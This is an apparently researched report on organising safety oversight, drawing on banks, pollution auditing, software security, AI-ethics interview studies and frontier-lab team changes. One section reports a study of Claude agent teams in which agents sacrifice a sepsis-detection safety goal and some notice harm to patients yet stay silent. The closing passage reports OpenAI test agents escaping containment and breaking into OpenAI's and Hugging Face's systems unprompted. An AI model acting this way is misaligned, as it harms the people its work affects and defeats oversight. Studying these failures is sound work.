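
The other two were whether an independent director with financial experience sat on the board's risk committee, and whether that committee met more often than average. The score mostly measures status and the board's attention, though Ellul and Yerramilli describe it as a measure of strength and independence. The score does not record whom the risk officer reported to.

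The main outcome was tail risk, the average loss on a bank's shares over the worst 5% of trading days in a year, which averaged 4.7%. In the analysis that compared each bank with itself over time, a bank whose score rose by one standard deviation (a typical amount of variation) had 13.2% lower tail risk the next year. That would reduce a 4.7% loss on a bad day to about 4.1%. In a simpler analysis, tail risk was 5.4% lower. Banks with high scores before the financial crisis also had fewer bad loans and higher profits in 2007 and 2008.

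Ellul and Yerramilli caution that a powerful risk officer may not be the reason a bank is safe, because a cautious bank may both take fewer risks and appoint such an officer. Some of their evidence fits this explanation. Banks that did badly in the 1998 Russian financial crisis did not strengthen their risk management any more than other banks did afterwards, which suggests that a bank's attitude to risk is hard to change. Further statistical tests indicated that shifts in banks' appetite for risk could not explain the whole result, but Ellul and Yerramilli admit that it is very difficult to separate the effect of the risk officer from that of the bank's attitude to risk.

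The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 later provided a better test. It required listed banks with at least $10 billion in assets to have a risk committee, and those with at least $50 billion to have a chief risk officer as well. *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk* (Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues, 2019) used data on 94 banks from 2005 to 2015. It compared banks that the law forced to change with banks that already complied, and banks just above each threshold with banks just below it. Neither the committee nor the officer reduced risk. One method gave weak evidence that appointing an officer increased risk.

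The two results are compatible because Ellul and Yerramilli measured how much standing a risk officer had, while the law only required banks to have one. A bank that appoints a risk officer to satisfy a regulator may give that person little standing. The estimate based on the law also applies mainly to banks that had resisted such an appointment and were close to the size thresholds, so it can't rule out a benefit at a bank that wanted a strong risk officer. Balasubramanyan and colleagues also cite a study by Aebi, Sabato and Schmid in which banks whose risk officer reported to the board had better share returns in 2007 and 2008.

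A risk officer can even make things worse. *The Hazards of Expert Control* (Dobbin 2017, with Kim Pernell and Jiwook Jung) examines why banks that appointed chief risk officers went on to hold more of the new and complex derivatives. One reason it gives is that the officers arrived wanting to maximise returns for a given level of risk, and derivatives looked like a good way to do it. In a University of Toronto article, Pernell added that the appointment signalled that someone was already handling risk, so managers elsewhere in the bank had less reason to police themselves. This is the best evidence from a real industry for the worry that a separate safety team lets everyone else relax, although the link from the signal to the managers' behaviour is an interpretation.

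### Who chooses and pays the auditor

In Gujarat, in western India, pollution auditors already worked for firms separate from the factories they audited. Since 1996 the state had required heavily polluting factories to hire an outside auditor, who visited three times a year, measured the pollution and reported to the regulator. The factory chose and paid the auditor. The regulator had to recertify audit teams every two years, no firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and auditors who filed inaccurate reports could lose their licence. Yet factories could buy a report for as little as $200 to $300, often less than it cost to take the measurements.

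Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year randomised trial with the regulator. All 473 eligible factories in two industrial regions took part. Half kept the old system, and the other half got a new one with four changes:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each factory at random.
- A central fund paid the auditors a flat fee, high enough to cover proper measurements and a modest profit.
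- Independent engineers made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings.
- In the second year, the auditors' pay depended on how accurate these visits showed them to be.

Under the old system, 29% of the readings falsely showed that a factory was within the legal limit, and a suspicious number fell just below the limit. The new system reduced these false reports by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Factories responded by cutting their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, and the dirtiest factories, which faced the harshest penalties, made the largest cuts.

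Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more truthfully for factories in the new one. This makes it unlikely that the new system simply attracted more honest people. How honestly an auditor in Gujarat reported depended heavily on who had chosen and paid them and on whether anyone might check. This is relevant to the common hope that AI companies need only hire people of good character.

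The trial cannot show which of the four changes mattered most, because every factory in the new system got all of them. Duflo and colleagues report some non-experimental evidence that paying for accuracy helped in the second year. They also warn that the results may not apply to other industries or countries.

The repeat visits would be the hardest part to copy for AI. A second engineer can measure the same chimney's emissions a few weeks later and get a comparable number, but there is no comparable measurement of the chance that a model will help someone build a weapon, or that it will deceive its developers. A company could still have a second team repeat a random sample of its safety tests without warning the first team, and could fund both teams from outside the building team's budget. That would catch careless or slanted testing, but not a hazard that neither team had thought to test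 for.

### Security specialists among the developers

The best-known case for integration comes from software security. In the early 2000s attackers repeatedly broke into Microsoft's products, and in 2002 the company paused much of its work on Windows to train developers and search the code for flaws. It later made this effort a standard procedure, the Security Development Lifecycle. Developers took security training every year. A central security team assigned each product team an adviser, who stayed with the product from early design until release. Product teams drew up threat models, lists of ways someone might attack the software, and fixed many of the problems themselves.

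Steve Lipner, who helped to run the programme, reported in 2004 that Microsoft had issued fewer than half as many serious security bulletins for Windows Server 2003 as for its predecessor, Windows 2000, over comparable periods after release. However, this is a before-and-after comparison by the company that made the product. The new version also shipped with many features switched off, so flaws in them exposed fewer customers. Switching them off was a sensible result of the security work, but it makes it hard to know how much the training and the advisers contributed.

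Microsoft's central security team also reviewed each product before it shipped and could send it back for more work. The programme is therefore evidence for combining embedded specialists with a separate check, which is close to what the Columbia investigators wanted for the shuttle. In security, outside attackers regularly show developers what they missed, which seldom happens in work on catastrophic AI risks.

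### Separating the assessment of a risk from the decision about it

American regulators had a similar argument in the early 1980s, about cancer-causing chemicals. Their work involved both risk assessment, which is estimating how much harm a substance does and to how many people, and risk management, which is deciding what to do about it and also involves cost, law and politics. Critics suspected that agencies such as the Environmental Protection Agency skewed their estimates to support decisions they had already made. An industry group, the American Industrial Health Council, wanted a central panel of scientists to take over the assessments.

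At Congress's request, a National Research Council committee gave its advice in a 1983 report, *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government*. The committee agreed that agencies should keep assessing risks distinct from deciding what to do about them. It said they should write down the scientific assessment, including its assumptions, before making a decision, and let outside scientists review it. But it advised against moving the assessors into a separate organisation.

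It had practical reasons. Assessors who do not know which options the decision-makers are considering may answer the wrong question, and decision-makers need somebody nearby who can explain what an estimate means and how uncertain it is. A separate body might also work to its own timetable and delay decisions. Nor would separation remove some of the judgements that critics disliked. Wherever they worked, scientists would often have to guess the effect of a small dose on people from the effect of a large dose on rats.

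The European Union separates the assessment of food risks from decisions about how to handle them. After the mad cow disease crisis, it set up the European Food Safety Authority in 2002 to assess risks, and left the decisions to the European Commission and national governments. Concern about public trust outweighed the convenience of having everyone in one organisation.

The same choice has come up in AI. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) considers how the US government might run a single national project to build AI as capable as people. She proposes a risk monitoring team, separate from the people who manage the risks, that would estimate the probability of a catastrophe at each checkpoint. A board with binding authority would approve the main decisions. She drew on interviews with experts, but nobody has tried her proposal.

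Anthropic's Risk Reports are closer to the 1983 advice, since Anthropic puts the assessment in writing without handing it to a separate organisation. But the American committee also relied on review by outside scientists. Criticism from colleagues is a weaker substitute because they share an employer with the people whose work they judge.

### Responsibility in teams of AI agents

In people, it is hard to separate a conflict of interest from the simpler problem of everyone assuming that someone else will act. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) studied the second problem in AI agents, which have no salary or promotion to protect. The researchers gave the same task to either a single agent or a team of nine, all running on the same model. In the ordinary team, one agent was the project manager and divided the work among eight coding agents, which could not message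 each other. The researchers repeated this with five of Anthropic's Claude models.

One task was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The agents had a safety goal of catching at least 95% of cases and a business goal of spending no more than $1,000 per patient on average. They could not meet both, and the researchers wanted to see which goal they would sacrifice. The test set had 100 patients, 28 of them with sepsis, so the program had to treat at least 27. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge cost $500, so even treating only 27 patients and discharging the other 73 would cost (27 × $4,000 + 73 × $500) ÷ 100 = $1,445 per patient.

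Teams sacrificed more safety than single agents did. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the team's program had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, and 5 points or less for the two weaker models. The gaps were smaller on a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, and Mythos Preview had the smallest. Testing a model working alone would not have shown a company how a team of agents using the same model would behave.

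To measure diffusion of responsibility, the researchers had another AI model read each agent's transcript and answer yes-or-no questions, supporting every yes with a quotation. The questions covered whether the agent ran the finished program on real data and whether it noticed that the program was harming patients. If it did notice, the model also checked whether it tried to fix the problem, passed it to someone else, or argued that it did not need fixing. Agents in teams tested the whole program less often and noticed harm less often, and some that noticed it said nothing. With Mythos Preview, agents in teams were also less likely to fix the harm they noticed.

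Srinivasan and colleagues then tried to improve the teams. In one version, the manager made one of the eight coding agents the safety lead, responsible for the whole program and allowed to change anyone's code. In another, the manager wrote a safety document before dividing up the work. The table shows the average improvement over the ordinary team across the five models, in percentage points.

| Arrangement | Sepsis cases caught | Recommended articles free of misinformation |
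|---|---|---|
| One agent, no team | +24.1 | +12.4 |
| Team with a group chat | +12.5 (could be chance) | +4.3 |
| Team with a safety lead | +26.4 | +1.5 (could be chance) |
| Team with a safety document | +15.2 | +5.3 |
| Team with both lead and document | +31.8 | +8.5 |

On the sepsis task, naming a safety lead helped as much on average as replacing the team with a single agent. Differences in testing, noticing problems and fixing them accounted for 76% of the lead's effect. They explained almost none of the effect of the document, which seems to have worked by making the agents more cautious in general. On the news task, naming a lead helped very little without the document, and the same behaviours explained much less of the gap.

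Several popular remedies did not reliably close the gap. The researchers told every coding agent that it was personally responsible for the safety of the whole system, much as a company might tell employees that "safety is everyone's job". They also tried requiring agents to report concerns to the manager and having them review each other's work. Peer review was unreliable even when the reviewers were instructed to look for safety problems.

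The safety lead in these tasks was a builder who wrote code alongside the others and had extra authority, so its success is evidence for giving one member of a building team a clear duty and the power to carry it out. Srinivasan and colleagues also tested a role closer to an independent safety function. In ten consulting assignments, some of them ethically dubious, they added an ethics lead outside the normal chain of delegation, with authority over the team. With Claude Opus 4.1, teams that had this lead wrote more ethical proposals than a single agent did, as scored by another AI model. The experiment did not compare the two kinds of lead on the same task, so we can't tell from it which is better.

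The model that read the sepsis transcripts had access to each run's outcome, which could have biased its answers even though it had to support them with quotations. The researchers randomly assigned the arrangements but not the agents' behaviour, so they can be confident that a safety lead helped on the sepsis task but less confident about why.

It is unclear how far these results apply to people. The agents behaved like the bank managers in Pernell's account even though they had no bonus at stake, so dividing up a task may be enough to produce the problem. But developers train these models to stay within their instructions, and a human engineer who saw a program discharging dying patients might well raise it with a colleague. The safety lead also had an easier job than a person would, because no manager with a deadline argued with it and it had no career to worry about. Columbia and Gujarat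 are better evidence of what happens under those pressures.

The evidence is more direct for the AI agents that now do much of the work at AI companies. A company that gives a project to a team of agents can easily name one of them as safety lead and test on its own tasks whether this helps. It could run a similar trial with human staff by naming a safety lead in a random half of its project teams, planting the same faults in every team's work and counting how many each team fixes.

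## Interviews with ethics staff and engineers in technology companies

Company records rarely show how a warning got lost. Someone may have softened a finding to stay on good terms with a colleague, or decided not to mention it. People will sometimes admit this to a researcher who promises them anonymity. Interviews are much worse at measuring how often it happens, because the samples are small, people with a grievance may be keener to talk, and researchers seldom hear both sides of a dispute. A survey can at least produce a number. IT Brew's *What to do when faced with a moral dilemma as a developer* (2026) reports that more than half of 421 software developers surveyed in 2024 had regretted the social impact of a project at their current company. We can't tell from that figure whether anyone objected to those projects, or what happened if they did.

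Many of the interviews have been with staff who work on "responsible AI" or "AI ethics". They measure harms, build tools to reduce them and advise product teams, so most of them are safeguard engineers by their main task.

### Launches, metrics and reorganisations

Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023), in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, interviewed 25 people, most of them current or former ethics staff at technology companies. They contacted more than 150 people, but many declined because of non-disclosure agreements or advice from company lawyers, and four participants refused to be recorded. These refusals could bias the results in either direction, since the people with the worst stories may also have had the most to lose by telling them.

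The first barrier they describe is the product launch. Product managers, who set a product's priorities and timetable, controlled the money and staff time that an ethics review needed. They were rarely hostile, and an interviewee called Sam (all the names are pseudonyms) remembered pressure to get the product out but no antagonism. Teams often asked for advice after training a model and shortly before releasing it, when there was little time left to change anything.

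Metrics were another obstacle. Companies judged teams on figures such as revenue or monthly users, and ethics staff had nothing comparable to offer. James, a doctoral student, interned at a company that made its money from user engagement. His team had to prove that the company would lose more by leaving its platform unchanged than by slowing it down, and he never saw evidence strong enough to show this. When ethics staff gave engineers tools for measuring fairness, the engineers asked what score counted as a pass, 80% or 85%, and often there was no clear answer.

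Constant reorganisation made both problems worse. James had three bosses in three months. Ethics staff relied on personal contacts to get anything done, so they had more to lose from a reshuffle than a team with formal powers would have.

Ali and colleagues also spoke to a director, Siva, who bristled at consulting his company's fairness team. He said that small teams could not audit every product and that ethical problems rarely surfaced at a well-managed company. Academics had repeatedly criticised his part of the company for racial bias in its algorithms. Siva was right that a small team can't audit everything, which is a good reason for builders to do more of the checking, but a manager who believes there are no problems is unlikely to ask them to. The researchers also wrote to ten product managers they knew at large technology firms. Of the six who replied, only one had heard of a responsible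 AI team at their company.

No procedure obliged anyone to listen, so people who objected did so at their own risk. Their promotions depended on launches and metrics, and Sam called it risky to be "very loud about putting more brakes on". Dave, who had started the AI ethics work at his previous company, left because he expected to be the one who found a serious fault just before a launch, with no protection if he reported it. Ayesha, a Black woman, observed that the people most committed to the work often came from marginalised groups, and said she had to stay diplomatic when facing some very hostile criticism.

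Ali and colleagues explain this as decoupling. They think AI ethics is especially prone to the kind in which staff follow a policy that has little effect on the outcome, because the results of ethics work are hard to measure and much of the pressure for it comes from outside the company. A company can hire an ethics team, publish fairness tools and hold workshops, and still ship much the same products.

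According to the theory behind decoupling, organisations set up such teams partly to look legitimate to outsiders. The interviews can't establish that motive, because they were mostly with the people who did the work, not the executives who created the teams. The executives may have wanted the ethics work done but wanted the launches more, a simpler explanation that fits just as well.

### One request and its outcome

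Between February and July 2023, Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer (2024) interviewed 26 people who worked on AI ethics at eight technology companies for *Minimum Viable Ethics*. One interviewee, an applied scientist identified as P15, worked at a company with clear ethics guidelines and a formal release procedure, so warnings should have had a better chance of being heeded there than at companies without them.

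Three months before a major product was due to ship, the company brought in P15 to help reduce its risks. P15 was told, "It doesn't matter what you find or what you think." Product teams did not give the ethics staff access to a test version that behaved like the one customers would use, so the staff had to write their own programs to collect the product's outputs.

P15 also described the release of a generative AI product, possibly the same one. The ethics team looked for ways people could misuse it and asked the product team to restrict certain sensitive inputs and outputs. The product team refused because it saw the feature as exciting and important to sell. After some argument, it accepted the ethics team's more cautious recommendations for other parts of the system but left the feature unchanged.

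In this case people noticed and reported the hazard, but the request failed when somebody had to act on it. The product team agreed to several changes, so a count of accepted recommendations would have made the episode look like a success. P15 and another participant said staff had already known about some of the problems that were widely reported after generative AI products came out.

Some product teams in the study made ethical decisions without consulting the ethics staff, arguing that builders know their systems best. The ethics staff said this sometimes produced fixes that missed the cause of the problem, which they then had to redo. We don't have the product teams' account of these cases.

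### What ethics staff manage to change

Ethics staff without authority over products won some arguments, usually by making a legal or business case rather than an ethical one. Appealing to the law worked best. One participant said that a single lawyer calling something a legal requirement would override any number of unhappy executives. Others presented ethical problems as product faults, for example by arguing that a chatbot that made things up would put off business customers. Public scandals also helped, because product teams would briefly accept almost any fix.

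Ahlawat and colleagues call the result "minimum viable ethics", after the minimum viable product, the most basic version that a company can release. Companies do the work that the law requires or that improves the product, and skip most other work. A manager who worked on fairness said that if there was no legal risk and a strong trade-off against the product's goals, "there's just virtually no way to get that work on the road today". An engineer at a social media company wanted to promote useful local content about civic life, but the product team resisted because there was too little of it to affect the team's main targets. This pattern is close to Christiano's worry that companies will fix the failures that make a product bad and neglect others that matter more. The interviews took place before laws such as California's SB 53, which should have given staff more legal arguments.

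For *Investigating Practices and Opportunities for Cross-functional Collaboration around AI Fairness*, Deng, Yildirim and colleagues (2023) held interviews and workshops with 23 people from 17 companies. A data scientist at one company had written a checklist to help teams spot racial bias, but the company repeatedly refused to adopt it. Every team already had to complete a privacy assessment before launching a product, so the data scientist and the privacy team added fairness questions to that form. Because the form was mandatory, nobody had to persuade product teams to fill it in, and people from other teams began asking to work on fairness. The data scientist still doubted that the arrangement would last without more support from senior leaders.

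Much of the work in this study consisted of translating between people in different jobs. Data scientists tended to judge a model by its outputs, while designers and product managers knew more about the customers but did not know how to turn their concerns into a test. Someone had to bring the two groups together, often as a volunteer. An engineer at a small start-up wrote an introduction to AI fairness in their spare time, and the company later gave it to all new employees. Most companies did not count such work in annual reviews. A product manager found that scoring models from 1 to 10 got engineers' attention because engineers "just don't like low scores", but others worried that such scores left out much of what fairness means.

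More formal arrangements seem to help. For *Where Responsible AI meets Reality*, Rakova, Yang and colleagues (2021) interviewed 26 people at 19 organisations in late 2019. More than half worked on responsible AI alone, and 11 did it as volunteers on top of their jobs. Interviewees credited progress to internal review boards, a way to escalate problems to management, and accountability built into normal workflows. They valued specialist roles both inside product groups and across several of them, so the study doesn't show that either arrangement is better.

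Some companies in the Ahlawat study had made an ethics review a standard part of every release. Product teams knew the review was coming and had to think about harms in advance, and senior leaders sometimes read the documents closely enough to question whether a team had cherry-picked its data. Participants said this gave them more leverage in negotiations, although product teams still made most of the final decisions.

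The idea of a veto came from a workshop that Rakova and colleagues held at a machine learning conference after their interviews. Several groups there wanted people at many levels, from ordinary employees to board members, to be able to stop an AI system without being overruled. The participants had chosen to attend because they cared about responsible AI, and they were proposing a veto rather than reporting on how one had worked.

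### Engineers who object to their own work

Builders who raise concerns run into many of the same limits. In *It's about power*, Widder, Zhen and colleagues (2023) surveyed 115 software practitioners about their ethical concerns at work and interviewed 21 of them. The most common concerns were military uses of their software (17 people), privacy (14), advertising (13) and surveillance (11). The study was not limited to AI, and only one interviewee worked for a very large technology company at the time. People took part because they had had concerns, so the study can't show how common such concerns are.

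Raising a concern tended to work when it posed little threat to the business. One engineer had experienced both outcomes. After several serious accidents had made everyone nervous, he noticed a fault in a simulation of construction cranes, and his company investigated and traced it to a data entry error. On another project, a client wanted software that rounded down the coordinates of properties, which could have wrongly denied some owners insurance. The engineer, who had lost belongings in a flood, suggested that the program return "maybe" for properties close to a boundary. The client said she didn't care, his manager threatened to fire him, and he quit.

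Others questioned the purpose of their whole company. An engineer who worked on preventing fraud at a payday loan company had no objection to that task, but he had doubts about the loans. He saw no point in raising them, because it would have meant asking the founders to close the business.

Some engineers managed to change their work. One machine learning researcher persuaded his managers to drop a system for identifying faces and make one that only checks whether two photos show the same person. He had ethical reasons, but he told them the team was too small for the harder project. Another refused to rush out an update to hospital software and told his manager to fire him if necessary, and the managers reconsidered. A third, who had to build a tool for getting past spam filters, deliberately built it badly.

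When engineers resigned, some companies hired replacements and carried on, but one client cancelled a project after the engineer left. Engineers with savings and no dependants found it easier to object, while those on US work visas who resigned might have to leave the country if they did not find another job quickly.

The people in this study had all recognised an ethical problem, which builders often fail to do. *The ethical agency of AI developers* (2023) draws on interviews with 40 developers, who had some authority to intervene in their projects but often did not realise how many ethical decisions they were making. For *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025), researchers sat in on meetings and held five formal interviews inside one technology organisation. They had set out to improve its checklists and audits, but concluded that the more pressing problem was that developers felt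 responsible AI (RAI) work had little to do with them and resisted it. Giving builders more safety work would not be enough to make them do it well.

### Newer studies and the missing frontier labs

For *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers*, Smith, Luka and colleagues (2025) interviewed 25 product managers who worked with generative AI and surveyed 303 people in product-related jobs. The managers saw themselves as upholding standards that senior leaders had set, not as gatekeepers who decide for themselves what is acceptable, although ethics staff and engineers often describe product managers as the people with the power. Some, usually at larger companies, assumed that another team had already dealt with the ethics. One, Peter, was "just trusting my colleagues" to have approved the tools. This is direct evidence that a specialist team can make others less careful, although the managers also complained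 that nobody had told them what responsible use meant.

In the survey, 20% of respondents had taken none of the eight listed precautions, and only 14% had deliberately attacked a system to find its weaknesses. The odds of having done such testing were about 14 times as high in organisations with a policy on generative AI, but the difference in likelihood is smaller than that. For example, if 5% of people in organisations without a policy did this testing, 14 times the odds would mean about 43% of people in organisations with one did, or roughly nine times the share. The policy may not have caused the difference, because an organisation that takes the risks seriously is more likely to both have a policy and do the testing.

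Very few interview studies come from inside frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable models. Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026) reviewed 161 studies published up to August 2025 in *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*. Of these, 106 used interviews, with an average of 27 participants, and only two ran controlled experiments. Deng and colleagues want researchers to follow companies over longer periods and observe the work directly. A few participants in the anonymous studies may have worked at a frontier lab, but readers cannot tell.

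Frontier labs may handle warnings better than the companies in these studies. They have published safety frameworks and formal reviews, and some of their builders joined because they worry about the dangers of AI. But they also compete to release models quickly, and P15's experience shows that a company can have a formal review and still be unwilling to delay a launch.

### Separation or lack of authority

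The researchers mostly blame a lack of authority to change products, along with incentives that reward launches. Ali and colleagues criticise leaders who created ethics teams without giving them the resources or the power to require changes. Ahlawat and colleagues describe ethics teams that sat within product or engineering divisions but still could not get product teams to act. The engineers in Widder's study worked on the products themselves and often knew exactly what to change, but a manager or client could refuse.

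Separation caused problems of its own. Ethics staff heard about products late and struggled to get access to them, and some product managers assumed that somebody else was checking. Moving the two groups closer together should help them notice more hazards earlier. It would help much less with a request like P15's, where the product team understood the concern and wanted the feature anyway.

However, none of these studies compares staff who could block a release with similar staff who could only advise. The case for giving ethics staff this authority therefore rests largely on accounts from people who never had it, and not all of them wanted it. Several participants in the Ahlawat study thought their job was to provide information and leave the trade-offs to others. P15 was frustrated when product teams compromised on ethics to move faster, but still thought product managers should make the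 final decision, because a model also has to be useful and affordable.

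## What happened when AI labs moved their safety teams

Outsiders learn about the frontier labs' safety teams mainly from announcements, leaked memos and people who have left. OpenAI's reorganisations have had the most coverage, and the main ones are listed below (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence).

| Date | Team | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Superalignment | Dissolved it and moved its work into wider research |
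| October 2024 | AGI Readiness | Disbanded it and spread its staff among other teams |
| Early 2026 | Mission alignment | Disbanded it and transferred its seven staff |
| July 2026 | All safety teams | Put them under a vice president of research and safety |
| End of July 2026 | Preparedness | Disbanded it, according to the Financial Times, which OpenAI denies |

### Superalignment and the promised computing power

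OpenAI set up the Superalignment team in July 2023 to find ways of controlling AI systems smarter than people. Its leaders were Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the company's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, who helped invent the training method that made chatbots useful. OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years. This was a substantial promise because computing power is an AI company's largest expense, and researchers can't test their ideas on large models without it.

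Sutskever and Leike both resigned in May 2024. *OpenAI No Longer Takes Safety Seriously* (Salib, 2024) quoted Leike's complaint that the team had been "struggling for compute" and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI dissolved the team within days and folded its work into broader research, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Fortune (2024). According to Tech Brew's summary, The New Yorker later reported that the team had received only about 1% to 2% of OpenAI's computing power, on the oldest hardware.

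The 2% figure is not directly comparable to the 20% OpenAI promised. The pledge covered four years, so on an even schedule the team was due about a fifth of it in the first ten months, or roughly 4% of the computing power OpenAI had in July 2023. OpenAI's total also grew after that, so 2% of the later total was more computing power than 2% of the July 2023 total. Still, Leike, who was in a good position to know, complained about the shortage at the time.

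The team had status, since one of its leaders was the chief scientist and the pledge was public, but it did not control the chips it needed. NASA's safety offices were in a similar position when they relied on the shuttle programme for money. Leike blamed the company's products, which needed the same chips and brought in revenue. Commercial pressure and the team's lack of authority over resources therefore explain this case better than its place on the organisation chart.

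Salib, a law professor, argued that the resignations showed the lab had abandoned safety. Both men could have moved to well-paid work on making AI more capable, he reasoned, and people who feared AI would not otherwise give up jobs at the leading lab. The resignations are weaker evidence than he suggested. Sutskever had another reason to leave, since he had fallen out with the chief executive, Sam Altman, and had written memos accusing him of lying. Leike joined Anthropic later that month to do similar research, so he gave up less than Salib supposed. Leike's specific complaint about computing power is better evidence than his resignation.

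### Fewer safety staff and two smaller teams

The losses went beyond one team. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on governance at OpenAI and quit in April 2024, told Fortune (2024) in August that about 30 people had been working on AGI safety and only about 16 remained. He did not think those who left had coordinated, and described them as "individually giving up". His figures are a former employee's estimate, but losing even half that many people would have mattered to such a small group.

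Fortune (2024) reported that Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, often had to settle arguments between safety researchers and commercial staff. The magazine's sources said that staff had only nine days to test GPT-4o's safety before its launch. A shared manager like Murati can rule for either side, and in the case of GPT-4o, the launch date seems to have taken priority.

The next two teams OpenAI disbanded did work closer to policy. AGI Readiness, led by Miles Brundage, advised on how prepared OpenAI and the world were for very capable systems. OpenAI created the mission alignment team in September 2024 to promote its stated mission of ensuring that AGI benefits everyone. When the company disbanded that team, its leader, Joshua Achiam, became "chief futurist", according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*.

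OpenAI's mission alignment team does not seem to have been responsible for testing models, so its closure is weak evidence about how carefully OpenAI checks its releases. A list of disbanded teams can make the changes look more dramatic than they were, because the teams had different jobs and some of their staff may have continued similar work under another manager.

### Safety under research, and the dispute over Preparedness

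The change in July 2026 affected far more people. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) described a memo in which Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff that the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, whose role OpenAI had expanded to vice president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, head of safety systems since 2024, was leaving, and Saachi Jain became interim head. This was the second time in under two years that OpenAI had put its safety organisation under a research leader.

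A manager who understands both kinds of work can settle many disagreements amicably. But Glaese is now responsible for both the progress of research and the people who may want to slow it down. Frequent changes of manager also make safety work harder, because safety staff without formal powers depend on personal contacts, as interviewees at other technology companies explained.

A few weeks later, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded Preparedness, the team that assessed whether its models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. OpenAI did this at the end of July and gave the team's work to senior staff in existing teams, with separate people responsible for biological risk and for cybersecurity. The company reportedly called this streamlining before its sale of shares to the public. Constantin (2026) argued in *OpenAI preparedness team*, an article based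 on that report, that no single team now had the whole picture.

An OpenAI spokesperson said, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," and added that the research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to Jain. In *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026), Engadget apologised for repeating the original claim and said it understood that the only change was that Dylan Scandinaro was no longer head of preparedness. The Financial Times had not withdrawn its report when Constantin's article was updated on 18 August.

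In both accounts, specialists in each kind of risk still do the work, and the separate head of preparedness is gone. The accounts differ mostly on whether the specialists still make up a team. For release decisions, it matters more whether anyone below Jain works full-time on comparing risks across all the areas and telling her when the total is too high. OpenAI had advertised for roughly that job only the previous December.

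### Resignations and dismissals

Individual departures are harder to interpret than team changes. Zoë Hitzig, a research scientist, left OpenAI in February 2026 because she believed its plan to put advertisements in ChatGPT would create "strong incentives to override its own rules" (Tech Brew, 2026). The same week, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had fired a senior safety executive who had opposed a plan to allow AI erotica. According to the radio station KFGO, OpenAI said it had dismissed her for sexually discriminating against a male colleague, an allegation she called "absolutely false". Outsiders cannot tell which account is right.

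Caitlin Kalinowski, who led robotics work at OpenAI, resigned in March over the company's agreement with the Pentagon. She thought surveillance of Americans and weapons that kill without human authorisation "deserved more deliberation than they got", Michigan Public (2026) reported. OpenAI replied that the agreement ruled out domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. Kalinowski was a builder who objected to a policy decision, mainly because of how it was made. A company that wanted its builders to do more policy work would have to consult them before signing such agreements.

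All these people left, and most of them spoke publicly. Safety teams that quietly persuade their managers don't make the news, nor do engineers who leave for better salaries. Until May 2024, OpenAI's exit agreements also barred departing staff from criticising the company, and those who refused to sign risked losing their shares. The number of public resignations is therefore a poor measure of how a company treats warnings, and it can't show that OpenAI treats them worse than a more secretive competitor does.

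A single case can disprove a general assurance, such as a company's claim that it acts on every serious warning. Emails and incident reports are the most useful evidence for this because they record what people knew before the outcome was clear.

### Google's move in the other direction

While OpenAI was bringing safety closer to research, Google planned in early September 2026 to move an AI responsibility team of about 90 people out of Google DeepMind and into global affairs, the part of the company closest to lobbying and public policy. DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) reported that some people inside Google worried the team would become less independent and less able to spot risks and cybersecurity threats in new models. Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety* also mentioned fears that the team would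 lose access.

The new reporting line made the team more independent of the builders. The builders' managers no longer manage it, and the lowest manager the two groups share now ranks above the head of DeepMind. But the move may not have made the team more independent of the company's interests. Global affairs has to defend Google's reputation with governments, so a finding that a new model is dangerous may be as unwelcome there as in the building team. OpenAI has a similar arrangement for its economic research. According to Gizmodo, the company's chief economist reports to its head of global affairs, and OpenAI has faced accusations of holding back research that shows AI in a bad light.

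The fear about access is also reasonable, because testers need unfinished models, computing time and answers from the people who trained the models, all of which are easier to get from colleagues in the same organisation. But staff who understand the tests could help the company's lobbyists avoid misleading lawmakers, and the builders' managers would no longer decide the testers' pay. Whether these benefits outweigh the loss of access probably depends on whether the team has a guaranteed right to test each model and whether anyone has to wait for its results.

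### Anthropic's arrangement and its critics

Under Anthropic's rules, the Responsible Scaling Officer and the chief executive decide together whether to release a model, so the officer has authority that NASA's safety staff lacked. In October 2024 Anthropic gave the job to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder who was already its chief science officer. A chief scientist understands the models, and the builders will listen to him. But he has a large stake in making the models more capable. The Columbia investigators criticised NASA for having an official review his own activities.

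Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's Safeguards Research team, resigned in February 2026. He wrote that he had repeatedly seen "how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions", according to Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic*. He did not give a specific reason for leaving. His remark is consistent with commercial pressure, but it does not identify a decision that went wrong or anyone who overruled him, so it is weaker evidence than Leike's complaint.

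### Warnings before the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their closed test environment. Without being told to, they broke into some of OpenAI's own systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was running the tests to find out how well its models could hack and what safeguards they would need before release. The harm therefore came from safety work, which doesn't fit well with the usual view that builders are careless and testers are careful.

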